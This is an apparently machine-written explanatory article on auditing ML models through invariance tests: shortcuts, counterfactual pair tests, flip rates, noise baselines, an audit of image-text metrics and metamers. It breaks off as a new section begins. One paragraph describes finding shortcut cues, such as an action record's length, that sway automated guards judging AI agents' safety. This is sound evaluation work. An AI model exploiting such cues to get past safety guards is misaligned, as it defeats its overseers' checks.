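# Auditing Models by Their Invariances: Finding Shortcuts and Unwanted Sensitivities

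## What an invariance audit looks for, and why test accuracy can miss it

An invariance audit examines a trained machine-learning model by altering its inputs in controlled ways, recording which alterations change the output and which don't, and comparing that record with what the task requires. The aim is usually to find out whether a model that scores well does so in the way its developers intended. An image classifier may have learned to recognize cows by their appearance or by the fields around them, and its score can be the same either way.

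That score is normally test accuracy. Developers hold back part of their labelled data before training, run the finished model on it, and count how often the output matches the label. This is easy to do and gives a useful estimate of how often the model will be right on more data of the same kind, but it doesn't show what the output depends on.

### Four ways a model can respond to a change

A model is invariant to a change in its input if its output stays the same, and sensitive to the change if its output differs. Kvinge, Emerson and colleagues (2022), in *In What Ways Are Deep Neural Networks Invariant*, give the strict version. Take a set $G$ of transformations, such as the rotations of an image by multiples of 45 degrees. A model $f$ is invariant to $G$ if

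$$f(gx) = f(x) \quad \text{for every input } x \text{ and every } g \in G.$$

Trained networks are rarely exactly invariant, so Kvinge and colleagues measure how far a model departs from invariance on average over a sample of data. Their mathematics requires the transformations to form a group (roughly, applying two in a row is equivalent to applying a third, and each has an inverse), and they concede that it does not cover ordinary changes such as a new background in a photograph. Auditors therefore often use a looser method, changing one thing in an input and comparing the model's outputs before and after. The result can depend on which output they compare. If a classifier's top label stays the same while its probability drops from 0.99 to 0.55, the model is invariant in its labels but sensitive in its probabilities.

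Whether a model should be invariant to a change depends on whether the change alters the correct answer. The literature calls whoever or whatever decides this the oracle. It may be a person, or a formal rule where the task has one. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) used a panel of people, and accepted that an altered image had a new correct label only if more than 70% of the panel agreed on that label. The correct answer either changes or stays the same, and so does the model's answer, which gives four cases.

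| | The correct answer stays the same | The correct answer changes |
|---|---|---|
| **The output stays the same** | Required invariance, working as it should | Excessive invariance: a fault |
| **The output changes** | Unwanted sensitivity: a fault | Sensitivity that the task calls for |

Unwanted sensitivity is the better-known fault. Research on adversarial examples, inputs deliberately altered to make a model err, long focused on tiny alterations that no human would notice but that change the output. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) argued in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* that this was only half the problem, because the networks they studied also kept their output fixed across a wide range of changes that should have changed it.

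Tramèr and colleagues define both faults formally, starting from an input $x$ that the model classifies correctly. Unwanted sensitivity means that some nearby input $x^*$ has $f(x^*) \neq f(x)$. Excessive invariance means that some nearby $x^*$ has $f(x^*) = f(x)$ although the oracle, which supplies the correct label, labels $x^*$ differently from $x$. The first definition doesn't use the oracle and instead assumes that a small enough change cannot alter the correct answer. That assumption can fail. In one of their images of handwritten digits, changing 20 pixels turns a 3 into a 5, and an excessively invariant model still outputs 3.

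Sometimes an altered input no longer shows anything relevant to the task, so the oracle cannot label it. Tramèr and colleagues set such inputs aside as "un-labelable", but an auditor has reason to keep them. If someone erases the cow from a photo and the classifier still outputs "cow" with undiminished confidence, that also counts as excessive invariance, because the output stayed the same after the evidence was removed.

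### Shortcuts and spurious features

The current use of the word "shortcut" goes back to Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020). *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* describes nested sets of decision rules. Of the rules that fit the training data, only some also fit fresh test data from the same source. The rest are overfitted, and an ordinary held-out test exposes them. Of the rules that pass this test, only the intended ones keep working when the data change in kind. The others are shortcuts, which work on the training and test data but rely on a feature that does not determine the answer. A held-out test cannot expose a shortcut, because a rule must pass that test to count as one.

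As a demonstration, Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were at the top left or bottom right. The moons were also smaller, so they had fewer white pixels. A rule based on shape, pixel count or position alone would correctly classify both the training set and the ordinary test set. The network learned to use position, so it did no better than guessing once the researchers broke the link between position and category.

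Position is a spurious feature here because it is correlated with the answer in the data but is not part of what makes the answer correct. Researchers have not agreed on a formal definition, as *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) points out. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, call a correlation spurious when we do not expect it to hold in the future as it did in the past. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) expresses a similar idea in terms of probability, saying that during training the spurious feature carries information about the target that the core feature lacks, but during deployment it carries none. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) instead calls a feature spurious if it is not relevant to solving the task in the intended way, however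 reliable it may be.

The waterbird example in that survey shows how the definitions differ. Waterbirds appear on water more often than landbirds do, and this will remain true, so a water background is a reasonable clue under the stability-based definition. Under the task-based definition, the background is spurious if the task is to classify the bird by its own characteristics, and the bird itself would be spurious if the task were to classify by habitat. An audit needs the task-based definition because the auditor seldom knows the deployment data in advance, and because a duck on a lawn is still a waterbird, however rare that is.

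### Two classifiers with the same score

The field's standard example involves cows. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) showed that a commercial image tagger gave "cow" a confidence of 0.99 for a cow in an alpine pasture but left "cow" out of its top five labels for cows on a beach. Arjovsky and colleagues turned this into a thought experiment by adding camels in deserts.

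Suppose a test set holds 500 photos of cows and 500 of camels. In 950 of the 1,000, the animal has its usual background, grass for cows and sand for camels. In the other 50, the backgrounds are swapped. A classifier that uses only the background gets all 950 usual photos right and all 50 unusual ones wrong, so it scores 95%. A second classifier that uses only the animal, and misidentifies 5% of the animals at random regardless of background, also scores 95%.

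Now an auditor makes two edited copies of every photo. The first changes only the background, and the second changes only the animal, replacing it with one of the other species.

| | Background classifier | Animal classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the 1,000 test photos | 95% | 95% |
| Outputs that flip after a background swap | 1,000 | 0 |
| Outputs that flip after an animal swap | 0 | about 905 |
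| Accuracy after a background swap | 5% | 95% |

(The 905 falls short of 1,000 because of the misreadings. The output flips when the classifier reads both animals correctly, which happens in 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25% of pairs, or misreads both, which adds 0.25%.)

The background classifier's one shortcut produces both faults. For example, it labels a photo of a cow on sand "camel". Compared with a photo of a cow on grass, this is unwanted sensitivity, because the output changes when the correct answer doesn't. Compared with a photo of a camel on sand, it is excessive invariance, because the output stays the same when the correct answer changes. Jacobsen and colleagues make the general point that the same misclassified input can count as either fault, depending on which input it is compared with.

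Either swap would be enough on its own for this classifier, but the two require different knowledge from the auditor. An auditor would swap backgrounds only if they already suspected that the background mattered. Swapping the animal requires no such suspicion. If replacing a camel with a cow leaves the output unchanged, something other than the animal is determining the output, though the swap doesn't show what it is.

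Real models seldom rely on one feature so completely, so the faults are usually a matter of degree. There is some evidence that they tend to occur together. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) analyses a two-layer network on a toy problem, where the true signal is a logical combination of features and a simpler spurious feature is also available. It proves that the spurious feature competes with the signal during training and eventually suppresses it, and that the spurious feature always dominates when the spurious correlation is as strong as possible. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) compared image networks trained on skewed data with networks trained on clean data, and found that shallow layers contributed mostly to encoding the spurious feature and deep layers mostly to forgetting the core one. This suggests that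 the faults are partly distinct inside the network, even when one skewed dataset causes both.

The same crossing of features works outside image classification. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) concerns robot controllers that receive a camera image and a written instruction. If each instruction came with its own irrelevant visual cue during training, the controller may rely on the cue and make little use of the instruction. The test pairs instruction A with cue B and instruction B with cue A, then counts the episodes in which the robot attempts the task that the cue accompanied in training.

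### Why equal accuracy can hide different rules

Accuracy is the probability that the output matches the label on inputs from one distribution. Many different functions can match the labels equally well there and still behave differently on other inputs. The two classifiers above give the same output on about 905 of the 1,000 test photos, but on only about 95 after the background swap. More test photos from the same source would only make the two accuracy estimates of 95% more precise.

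A developer could find the problem without editing any photos by separately scoring the 50 photos with unusual backgrounds. The background classifier gets none of them right, while the animal classifier gets about 47 or 48. This works only if someone has recorded each photo's background and the test set includes unusual photos. If all 1,000 photos had shown the usual background, the background classifier would have scored 100% and beaten the animal classifier.

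Training that selects only for accuracy can miss shortcuts too. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training pipeline underspecified if it can return many predictors with equally strong held-out performance. A pipeline sensitive only to that performance, they note, chooses among them arbitrarily. They also describe a worse case, in which a model must use the spurious feature to get the best possible score on the training distribution, so pursuing the last gains in accuracy favours the shortcut.

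Beery and colleagues found a large hidden gap in real photographs taken by camera traps, which are motion-triggered wildlife cameras. Their classifier had an error rate of 19% on new pictures from locations it had seen in training and 41% on pictures from other locations in the same region. An ordinary test set would have contained only pictures from the training locations. A new location changes the lighting and camera angle as well as the background, so any of these could contribute to the gap. When Beery and colleagues cropped the pictures to the animals, the error rates fell to 8% and 20%, but the rate at new locations was still more than double. A drop in accuracy on new data shows that something has gone wrong, but it doesn't isolate the feature responsible. Editing one feature and keeping the rest the same comes closer to doing so.

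Invariance alone does not make a model good. A function that outputs "cow" for every input is invariant to background, lighting and angle and has no unwanted sensitivity, but it also ignores which animal is shown. Arjovsky and colleagues make an equivalent point using "invariance" in a different sense, to mean a relation between features and target that holds across data sources. They note that a predictor that uses no features is perfectly invariant but predicts poorly.

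Kvinge and colleagues compared image networks trained on handwritten digits with untrained networks that had random weights. The untrained networks' output probabilities were far more invariant to rotation than those of the trained networks, probably because an untrained network hardly responds to its input at all. However, the untrained networks' internal features just before the output were less invariant than those of the trained networks. A high invariance score can therefore mean that a model has learned to ignore rotation, or that it has learned nothing. An audit that tests only harmless changes cannot distinguish these cases, so it also has to include changes that should alter the output.

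An audit also has to keep facts about the data separate from facts about the model. *Shortcut Sensitivity in Agent-Safety Evaluations* (2026) does this in three stages for automated guards that judge whether an AI agent's behaviour is safe. The auditor picks a candidate cue, such as the length of the agent's record of actions, and checks in turn whether the cue predicts the benchmark's labels, whether the guard's decisions vary with the cue, and whether editing the cue flips those decisions. A cue can predict the labels strongly even if editing it flips decisions only in some parts of the data. If a decision does not flip, that is weak evidence that the guard ignores the cue, because the underlying score may still have changed, or another feature may carry the same information.

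A full audit begins with a list of input changes that should preserve the correct answer and others that should alter it, with an oracle to confirm which is which. The auditor applies these changes to real inputs and counts how often the output changes. The list contains only what somebody thought of, so the auditor then searches for other invariances, for instance by building metamers (different inputs that produce the same response in the model) or by removing the evidence to see whether the answer stays the same. If something suspicious turns up, the auditor traces it to a particular feature. Finally, the auditor judges what the result proves, which is easier after running the same tests on one model known to use the shortcut and another known not to.

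## Listing the changes that should not matter and testing them in pairs

An audit starts with a specification that lists changes an auditor might make to an input and states what should happen to the output after each one. Many entries are easy to write. A sentiment classifier, which labels a text as positive, negative or neutral, should give a complaint about a flight the same label whether the flight is to Denver or San Jose. The label should change if someone turns "I love the food" into "I don't love the food".

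Whether an edit should change a model's answer depends on the task. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) tested models that judge whether two questions from the website Quora ask the same thing. Replacing "Hillary Clinton" with "Nicole Perez" in both questions leaves the correct answer unchanged, but replacing a name in only one makes the correct answer "not duplicates". The language model BERT, trained for this task, failed 11.8% of the tests in which the name changed in both questions, which is unwanted sensitivity. When the name changed in only one, it still called the questions duplicates in 35.1% of cases, which is excessive invariance. An auditor who tested only the harmless edit would have missed this more frequent fault.

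People may disagree about whether some changes should affect a model's output. A model that estimates breast cancer risk should react to the patient's sex, because men rarely get the disease, while a model that looks for a broken wrist on an X-ray should ignore it. Doctors may disagree about cases in between, such as how much weight sex should have in judging chest pain. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, call this a "problem-specific judgement" that each analyst has to make. In their example, a model that predicts a film review's star rating may or may not have good reason to use the film's genre. An auditor can list disputed changes separately, measure how the model responds to them, and report the results without scoring them as passes or failures.

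### Counterfactual invariance

Veitch and colleagues also turn the required invariances into a formal condition. Let $X$ be the input, $Y$ the correct label, and $Z$ a property that should not influence the prediction. Write $X(z)$ for the input as it would have been if $Z$ had had the value $z$ and all else had stayed fixed. A predictor $f$ is counterfactually invariant to $Z$ if

$$f(X(z)) = f(X(z')) \quad \text{almost everywhere, for all values } z, z' \text{ of } Z.$$

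"Almost everywhere" allows exceptions with probability zero. The condition doesn't require the changes to form a group, so it covers changes to backgrounds, names and a patient's sex as well as rotations.

Nobody observes both $X(z)$ and $X(z')$. A patient has one medical record, and the record the same patient would have if they were the other sex does not exist. Changing "he" to "she" throughout does not reliably recreate it, because any mention of a prostate examination will remain. Veitch and colleagues therefore consider the full condition impossible to check, and treat edited pairs as a way to produce some of the counterfactuals.

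They then ask what pattern an invariant predictor would show in unedited data. Their central finding is that the pattern depends on how the data came about. In the table, $\perp$ means "is statistically independent of" and a vertical bar means "among cases with the same".

| How the data arose | Example | What an invariant predictor must satisfy |
|---|---|---|
| The label causes the text | Predicting a film review's star rating, with genre as $Z$ | $f(X) \perp Z \mid Y$ |
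| The text causes the label, and a hidden common cause links $Y$ and $Z$ | Predicting how many "helpful" votes a product review gets, with its sentiment as $Z$ | $f(X) \perp Z$ |
| The text causes the label, and the way people selected the data links $Y$ and $Z$ | The same task, with a dataset that leaves out some reviews | $f(X) \perp Z \mid Y$, if the link is purely spurious |

Suppose 70 of 100 reviews of romantic comedies are favourable, but only 40 of 100 reviews of horror films are. A perfect predictor that uses only the reviewer's opinion outputs "favourable" for 70% of the romantic comedy reviews and 40% of the horror reviews. An auditor who expected equal rates would wrongly conclude that it uses genre. Among favourable reviews alone, it outputs "favourable" every time for both genres, which meets the requirement in the first row of the table.

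When the label comes from helpful votes, comparing reviews that have the same label can mislead. Perhaps people who buy books write happier reviews and also give more helpful votes. A happy review can then get many votes with less quality, so among highly voted reviews, a model that scores only quality will give the happy ones lower scores. Here the auditor should compare all happy reviews with all unhappy ones.

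If $Z$ is a protected attribute such as sex or race, independence overall is the fairness criterion called demographic parity, and independence among cases with the same label is the one called equalized odds. Veitch and colleagues point out that the causal structure determines whether counterfactual invariance implies demographic parity or equalized odds.

The right pattern is necessary for invariance but does not prove it. A model's output could flip for every patient when the recorded sex changes, from yes to no for half of them and from no to yes for the rest. If men and women are each split evenly between these two groups, the model outputs yes for 50% of each sex, so the rates match even though every patient's output depends on recorded sex.

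To see how much the pattern reveals in practice, Veitch and colleagues trained BERT on Amazon clothing reviews in which they had altered "the" and "a" to carry a spurious code. During training, they penalized some models for departing from the pattern that matched the data's causal structure and others for departing from the mismatched one. When they switched the code in the test reviews, the label flip rate fell as low as 1.4% with the matching penalty and 2.8% with the mismatched one. On reviews without the code, the mismatched penalty could make a model more sensitive to swapped adjectives. An auditor therefore has to know the causal structure to rely on unedited data, but not to run a pair test, which requires believable edits instead.

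### Running a pair test

Software engineers worked out the logic of pair tests long before they had language models to test. As Terragni (2026) recounts in *From Untestable to Testable*, Chen, Cheung and Yiu proposed metamorphic testing in 1998 for programs whose correct output is unknown or too expensive to establish. A tester may not know the square of some large number, but does know that the number and its negative must have the same square. Such a rule about how outputs must be related when inputs are related is a metamorphic relation. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models*, define it as a relation

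$$R \subset X^n \times Y^n, \quad n \ge 2,$$

over $n$ inputs and their $n$ outputs, where $X$ and $Y$ now stand for the sets of possible inputs and outputs. A correct program must satisfy it, so a violation indicates a fault even if nobody knows which output is wrong. Invariance is the special case $f(x_1) = f(x_2)$. Other relations require a particular change: if a program extracts relations from text and the tester swaps "parent" and "child" in a sentence, the extracted relation should reverse.

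A pair test for invariance goes as follows.

1. The auditor picks a source input, say "The movie is good."
2. A transformation turns it into a follow-up input, say "The movie is excellent."
3. The model runs on both, and the auditor records both outputs.
4. A comparison rule decides whether the outputs count as the same.
5. After many such pairs, the auditor computes the flip rate.

For $m$ source inputs $x_i$ and a transformation $t$, the flip rate is

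$$\text{flip rate} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbf{1}\left[f(t(x_i)) \neq f(x_i)\right],$$

where the bracketed term counts 1 for a flip and 0 otherwise. The film example comes from Zheng and colleagues, who use it for a classifier with three labels. It would be a bad test for a model that predicts one to five stars, since "excellent" may deserve a star more than "good". Whether a change is harmless depends on how finely the output is graded.

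When an audit uses several transformations, the result depends on how flipped answers are counted. Liao, Zhang and Chen (2021), in *ML4ML*, describe a common score that counts an input as consistent only if the model keeps its answer under every transformation in the set. Suppose an auditor rotates each picture by 30 different angles, and each rotation flips 2% of the answers independently of the others. The average flip rate is 2%, but the model keeps its answer under all 30 rotations for only $0.98^{30}$, or about 55%, of the pictures. An auditor who reports only one of these figures has to state which one it is.

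Ribeiro and colleagues' testing method, CheckList, uses three types of test, two of which are metamorphic. They ran the tests on commercial sentiment classifiers in late 2019, and the failure rates below are for Google's classifier.

| Test type | What the tester does | Example | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum functionality | Writes simple cases with known labels | "I didn't love the food" should be negative | 76.4% on negation |
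| Invariance | Makes a change that preserves the label | A tweet about flying to Cuba becomes one about flying to Canada | 20.8% on place names |
| Directional expectation | Makes a change that should move the output in a known direction, or at least not in the opposite one | Adding "You are lame." should not make the sentiment more positive | 34.6% on added negative phrases |

Invariance and directional tests work on unlabelled text because they only compare outputs with each other. Minimum functionality tests need labels, but they catch a model that answers "neutral" to everything, which would pass the invariance tests. CheckList also supplies a list of capabilities to test, such as negation, the order of events and the handling of names. In small user studies, CheckList led people to write more tests and find more faults. CheckList describes the list as a starting point for users to extend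 with capabilities specific to their task.

### Subtracting the noise

A flipped answer can be attributed to the edit only if the model would have kept its answer without the edit. Language models often change their answers even when the prompt stays the same, because they usually pick their words partly at random. Zheng and colleagues note that identical prompts can produce different outputs even when the software always picks the most likely word, because of how the program and the hardware carry out the calculation.

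Suppose an auditor runs 200 pairs and counts 24 flips, a flip rate of 12%. The auditor then sends the 200 unchanged inputs again, and 10 answers differ from the first run, a rerun baseline of 5%. About 10 flips would be expected even if the edit did nothing, so the edit accounts for roughly 14 of the 24, or 7 percentage points.

With only 200 inputs, that estimate is rough: treating the two counts as independent gives a 95% interval from about 1.6 to 12.4 points. A paired comparison makes better use of the data, because both counts come from the same inputs. Suppose 6 inputs flipped both times, 18 only after the edit and 4 only on the rerun. If the edit had no effect, each of the 22 inputs that flipped only once would be equally likely to fall in either group. A split at least as lopsided as 18 to 4 would then occur about 0.4% of the time, so the edit almost certainly had an effect.

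To tell which flips the edit caused, the auditor has to run each version several times, because the baseline doesn't show this. If the model answers "yes" in ten runs out of ten before the edit and in one out of ten afterwards, the edit clearly changed its answer. A drop from six to five is probably noise. These have to be fresh runs, since many test set-ups store a model's first answer and return it whenever the same input is repeated, which would give a baseline of zero however noisy the model is.

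An audit may need a second kind of baseline even when the model is fully deterministic. If an auditor adds the word "African" to a caption and the score drops, the cause may be the word's meaning or just the presence of an extra word. The auditor can separate the two by adding a bland word of similar length instead, such as "typical".

### Reporting scores beside flips

The flip rate depends on both the model and how close the test inputs' scores are to the decision threshold. If an edit lowers the probability of "positive" by 0.15 for every text, no label flips when all the texts start at 0.95, but every label flips when they all start at 0.60. The model depends equally on the edited feature in both cases, but only the change in score shows this.

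Comparison rules can also hide changes. Ribeiro and colleagues count an invariance test as failed only if the predicted label changes and the probability moves by more than 0.1. This sensibly ignores a shift from 0.52 to 0.49, but it also passes a model whose probability falls from 0.95 to 0.55, because the label stays the same. Liao and colleagues compared twelve image classifiers with almost identical accuracy under rotation, but one measure of how far their top confidence scores moved ranged from 0.007 to 0.016. Their inner layers also differed visibly.

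Averages can hide flipped answers when opposite changes cancel out. In *perturber*, Tran (2026) describes a set of edits that replace words with others that people easily confuse. The edits changed about fifty answers on each model tested, but accuracy hardly moved because they corrected nearly as many answers as they broke. Rises and falls in scores can also cancel out in an average score change, so auditors should also report the average absolute change.

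### Checking that the edit keeps the correct answer

These tests assume that the specification is right about each edited input, but edits often go wrong. A misspelling can produce a different word, and a paraphrase can shift the meaning. Terragni, whose group has run about 560,000 metamorphic tests on language models, lists such errors among the causes of false alarms. Sometimes a formal rule shows that the correct answer stays the same. If question A duplicates question B, then B duplicates A, so swapping them cannot change the correct answer. More often, the auditor has to ask people or another model whether the answer stays the same.

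Tran's software library includes 68 text edits, with figures for how often a language model, Llama-3.3-70B, judged that the edited text kept its meaning. It always did so for changes to layout, to conventions such as quotation marks, and to the spaces around a text, but only 74% of the time for word-level edits such as typos and synonyms. If about a quarter of the pairs may differ in meaning, an auditor can't treat the whole flip rate as unwanted sensitivity.

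A model used as a judge needs checking, since it might label every pair "same". Tran included edits that deliberately change the content, and the judge labeled only 15% of those "same" on average, against 67% of the edits meant to preserve meaning. He also measured how many characters each edit changed, because a high rate of "same" labels means little if the text barely changed. These checks show that the judge can tell large changes from small ones. It may still miss subtle changes, especially if it shares blind spots with the model under test.

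The edit must also change nothing else. Moving an object within a photograph can leave a visible seam, and the seam itself may change the model's output. The auditor can measure such traces, discard the worst cases and check whether the result still holds.

### An audit of image-text metrics

Researchers often evaluate captioning systems with automatic metrics, which take an image and a caption and return a score for how well they match. *Do Image-Text Metrics Respect Semantic Invariances?* (Agarwal, Patel and colleagues, 2026) audits five metrics that need no human-written reference caption. CLIPScore and PAC-S compare numerical representations of the image and the text. UMIC and FLEUR use learned models to score caption quality. The fifth is the language model GPT-5, instructed to rate each caption from 0 to 10.

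The main test images came from three public collections (COCO, OpenImages and Objects365) and each showed one dominant object. Captions followed templates such as "There is a [object]." The audit had three families of changes:

- **Spatial:** turning the image upside down or mirroring it, rotating it by 10 degrees, and cutting out the object and moving it to another corner of the same background.
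- **Object:** comparing scores across objects of different sizes and categories.
- **Wording:** adding an adjective about culture, price, gender or emotion that the picture neither confirms nor contradicts, with neutral words of similar length as controls.

To check that the edits kept the caption correct, three annotators looked at each of 480 pairs. In 467 of them (97.3%), a majority found the caption acceptable for both versions, and in 464 a majority had no preference between the versions. The pooled figure makes the audit look slightly better than it should, because "partially correct" counted as acceptable and a third of the pairs tested blurring, which served only as a control. Only 40 pairs tested moving the object. But when Agarwal and colleagues dropped every pair in which a majority rated either version only partially correct, the median score changes moved by at most 0.3 percentage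 points.

The table gives the median change in score on COCO, in per cent. For the moved object, it compares the bottom-right corner with the top-left, and for the adjectives, it compares the caption that contains them with a neutral one.

| Change | CLIPScore | PAC-S | UMIC | FLEUR | GPT-5 judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upside down | +6.9 | +7.0 | +6.8 | +6.6 | +6.8 |
| Object moved | +8.3 | +8.7 | +8.3 | +8.4 | +8.6 |
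| Rotated by 10 degrees | +5.1 | +4.4 | +4.6 | +4.8 | +4.4 |
| "American" | +1.2 | +1.0 | +0.9 | +0.8 | +0.8 |
| "African" | −7.0 | −6.3 | −5.8 | −5.2 | −5.4 |
| "cheap" | +2.0 | +1.2 | +1.0 | +0.8 | +0.9 |
| "expensive" | −6.2 | −5.8 | −5.0 | −4.6 | −4.8 |

The adjectives are a good example of a disputed change, because a metric could reasonably lower the score of any caption that makes a claim the picture doesn't support. But a general penalty for unsupported words cannot explain why the score fell for "African bed" and rose slightly for "American bed", which is just as unsupported. In a set of 732 captions written by people, CLIPScore also scored those containing "African" about 5% lower than neutral versions. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that the text model behind CLIPScore places some of these adjectives nearer to words like "bad" and "ugly". They report a correlation of about 0.7,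 but for the cultural adjectives it is based on only seven words.

The spatial results are harder to interpret. Blurring the image changed the scores much less than moving the object did, so loss of detail is an unlikely cause. Editing seams are also unlikely, since discarding the images with the worst traces reduced CLIPScore's shift only from 8.4% to 8.1%. It is still odd that every metric scored photographs higher when they were upside down, and that five metrics of such different designs agreed to within half a point. All five used the same resizing and cropping, which may explain some of the effect. When the audit repeated the flip on three other caption collections, the metrics agreed less. CLIPScore rose by about 7% and the GPT-5 judge's score by about 3%.

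The size and category results are weaker evidence because they compare different photographs, so they are not pair tests. All five metrics gave their highest scores to objects that filled 50–70% of the frame, and animals scored above people. CLIPScore's medians on COCO also appear inconsistent. The lowest for any category is 0.826, while the highest for any size is 0.621, which is impossible if both describe the same scores on the same images.

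To estimate the practical harm, Agarwal and colleagues simulated two captioning systems whose scores differed by 0.7 points on a 100-point scale. They added a shift to each score, drawn at random from the shifts they had measured, and counted how often the order reversed. With CLIPScore, this happened in 36% of draws for moved objects, 28% for upside-down images and 12% for words about price. The maximum possible with this method is 50%, the same as a coin toss. These figures fit a decision about a single image, such as which of two captions to keep, better than they fit the risk to leaderboards that the paper describes. A leaderboard averages over many images, so independent shifts would mostly cancel.

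The audit also left out the rerun baseline. The GPT-5 judge ran at its least random setting, and the software stored its answers, so a repeated question always got the same reply. The consistent shifts in its scores across many images are unlikely to be noise, but these data don't show how much a single score would have varied if the judge had answered the same question again.

As a remedy, Agarwal and colleagues measure how much each score moves under the audit's edits and subtract a multiple of that amount from the score. This cut CLIPScore's median spatial sensitivity from 5.4 to 2.7 and changed its agreement with human preferences between captions by less than one percentage point on each of three collections. The correction works only for changes that someone has thought to test.

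## Building different inputs that the model treats as the same

Pair tests start from a change to an input and measure the model's response. An auditor can also start from a response, such as the class scores a model gives to a photo of a cow, and construct other inputs that produce the same scores. If one of those inputs shows a truck, the auditor has found an excessive invariance without having to choose in advance which changes to test.

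Such inputs are called metamers, a term from research on colour vision. Two lights with different mixtures of wavelengths can look identical because the human eye has only three types of colour sensor, and many mixtures produce the same three responses. A neural network also reduces a large input to fewer numbers, so it has metamers too.

### Pre-images

The pre-image of a response is the set of all inputs that produce it. Jacobsen and colleagues define three kinds of pre-image, which differ in what the auditor holds fixed. In the table, $x$ is the reference input, $F_i$ is the network up to layer $i$, $F$ is the network up to its raw class scores (the logits), and $D$ picks the class with the highest score.

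| Pre-image | What stays the same | Condition on another input $x^*$ |
|---|---|---|
| Layer | All activations (the units' numerical outputs) at layer $i$ | $F_i(x^*) = F_i(x)$ |
| Logit | The scores for all classes | $F(x^*) = F(x)$ |
| Decision | The top class | $D(x^*) = D(x)$ |

If each layer takes only the previous layer's output as input, two inputs that match at one layer also match at every later layer. The layer pre-image therefore lies inside the logit pre-image (a level set of the class scores), which lies inside the decision pre-image. Two ordinary photos of cows should share a decision pre-image. But if a photo of a cow and a photo of a truck share a logit pre-image, the model's output cannot distinguish them, even by confidence.

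Large pre-images are unavoidable. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, while a classifier for ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, outputs 1,000 scores. Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks*, give a way to count the freedom this leaves. If the input has $d$ features and small changes to it can move the response in $r$ independent directions, then

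$$\text{local dimension of the metamer set} = d - r.$$

A layer of 64 units that takes 1,000 features as input has $r \le 64$, so at least 936 independent directions leave its response almost unchanged. A classifier has to ignore most of what varies between pictures, so this invariance is excessive only if the ignored differences matter to the task.

### Swapping what the classifier ignores

An ordinary network discards information about its input, so it can't be run backwards. Jacobsen and colleagues built an image classifier that keeps all of it. The classifier outputs as many numbers as it takes in, uses the first few as class scores $z_s$, and does not use the remaining variables $z_n$ to classify. They then construct a metamer in three steps, which they call metameric sampling.

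1. Run the network on image A and keep its class scores $z_s$.
2. Run it on image B and keep its remaining variables $\tilde{z}_n$.
3. Join the two and run the network backwards: $x_{\text{met}} = F^{-1}(z_s, \tilde{z}_n)$.

In a small example, the input is two numbers, $(a, b)$, the class score is $a + b$, and the ignored variable is $a - b$. The input $(3, 1)$ has a score of 4 and an ignored value of 2, and $(1, -7)$ has a score of −6 and an ignored value of 8. Solving $a + b = 4$ and $a - b = 8$ combines the first input's score with the second's ignored value. The solution is $(6, -2)$, a different input with the same score as $(3, 1)$.

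The method's cleanest test is an artificial task in which a formula determines the correct label. Each point lies on one of two spheres in 100 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 10, and the network classifies points by sphere. After training on 500,000 points, it classified all 100,000 held-out points correctly. Yet Jacobsen and colleagues could use metameric sampling to move any point from the inner sphere to the outer one without changing the network's prediction.

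They use a hand-written classifier, which also reaches perfect accuracy, to explain how this can happen. It ignores the last of the 100 coordinates, computes the distance from the centre using the other 99, and answers "outer" if the result exceeds 5.5. Leaving out one coordinate typically reduces an outer point's distance from 10 to about 9.95, so the answer is right. An outer point can fool this classifier only if its last coordinate is larger than about 8.35 in either direction, which is true of fewer than one random point in $10^{25}$. But an auditor who knows the rule can take a point on the inner sphere and raise its last coordinate to just under 10. This moves the point to the outer sphere, and the classifier still answers "inner".

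Jacobsen and colleagues applied the same procedure to handwritten digits and to ImageNet. The metamers looked like image B, but the network gave them exactly the same scores as image A, which for ImageNet meant matching scores on all 1,000 classes. The ImageNet network was a reasonable classifier for its time, misclassifying 29.5% of the validation pictures, compared with 30.4% for the widely used ResNet-18 and 24.7% for the larger ResNet-50.

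The result might have been peculiar to invertible networks, so they also tested an ordinary one, ResNet-152. They adjusted the pixels of one picture over 3,000 steps until the network's scores for it approximately matched its scores for a different picture. Here too, images with completely different content could get nearly the same scores.

Their explanation is that the usual training objective, the cross-entropy loss, doesn't require a network to use all the evidence. It rewards a high probability for the correct label. Writing $I$ for mutual information, the amount that one variable reveals about another, the information about the label $y$ in an invertible network splits into two parts:

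$$I(y; x) = I(y; z_s) + I(y; z_n \mid z_s).$$

Cross-entropy increases the first part, but once a few features predict the label well enough, it provides no incentive to use others that would predict it equally well. In the digit network, a separate classifier trained only on the ignored variables had an error rate of 0.34%, compared with 0.39% for the class scores. The ignored variables therefore also held enough information to identify the digit, but the network used only the class scores.

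To address this, Jacobsen and colleagues train a second classifier to read the label from the ignored variables, and train the main network to make that classifier fail. They also add a loss term that encourages the class scores and the ignored variables to be independent. After this training, swapping the ignored variables changed a digit's style but no longer changed its identity. The separation was still incomplete, since a classifier trained on the ignored variables got about 72% of test digits right, compared with about 10% for guessing.

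### Starting from noise

A metamer can reveal a fault only if someone judges what it shows. Jacobsen and colleagues relied mostly on example pictures. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) instead ran controlled experiments with people, using ordinary vision and hearing networks. They build a metamer as follows.

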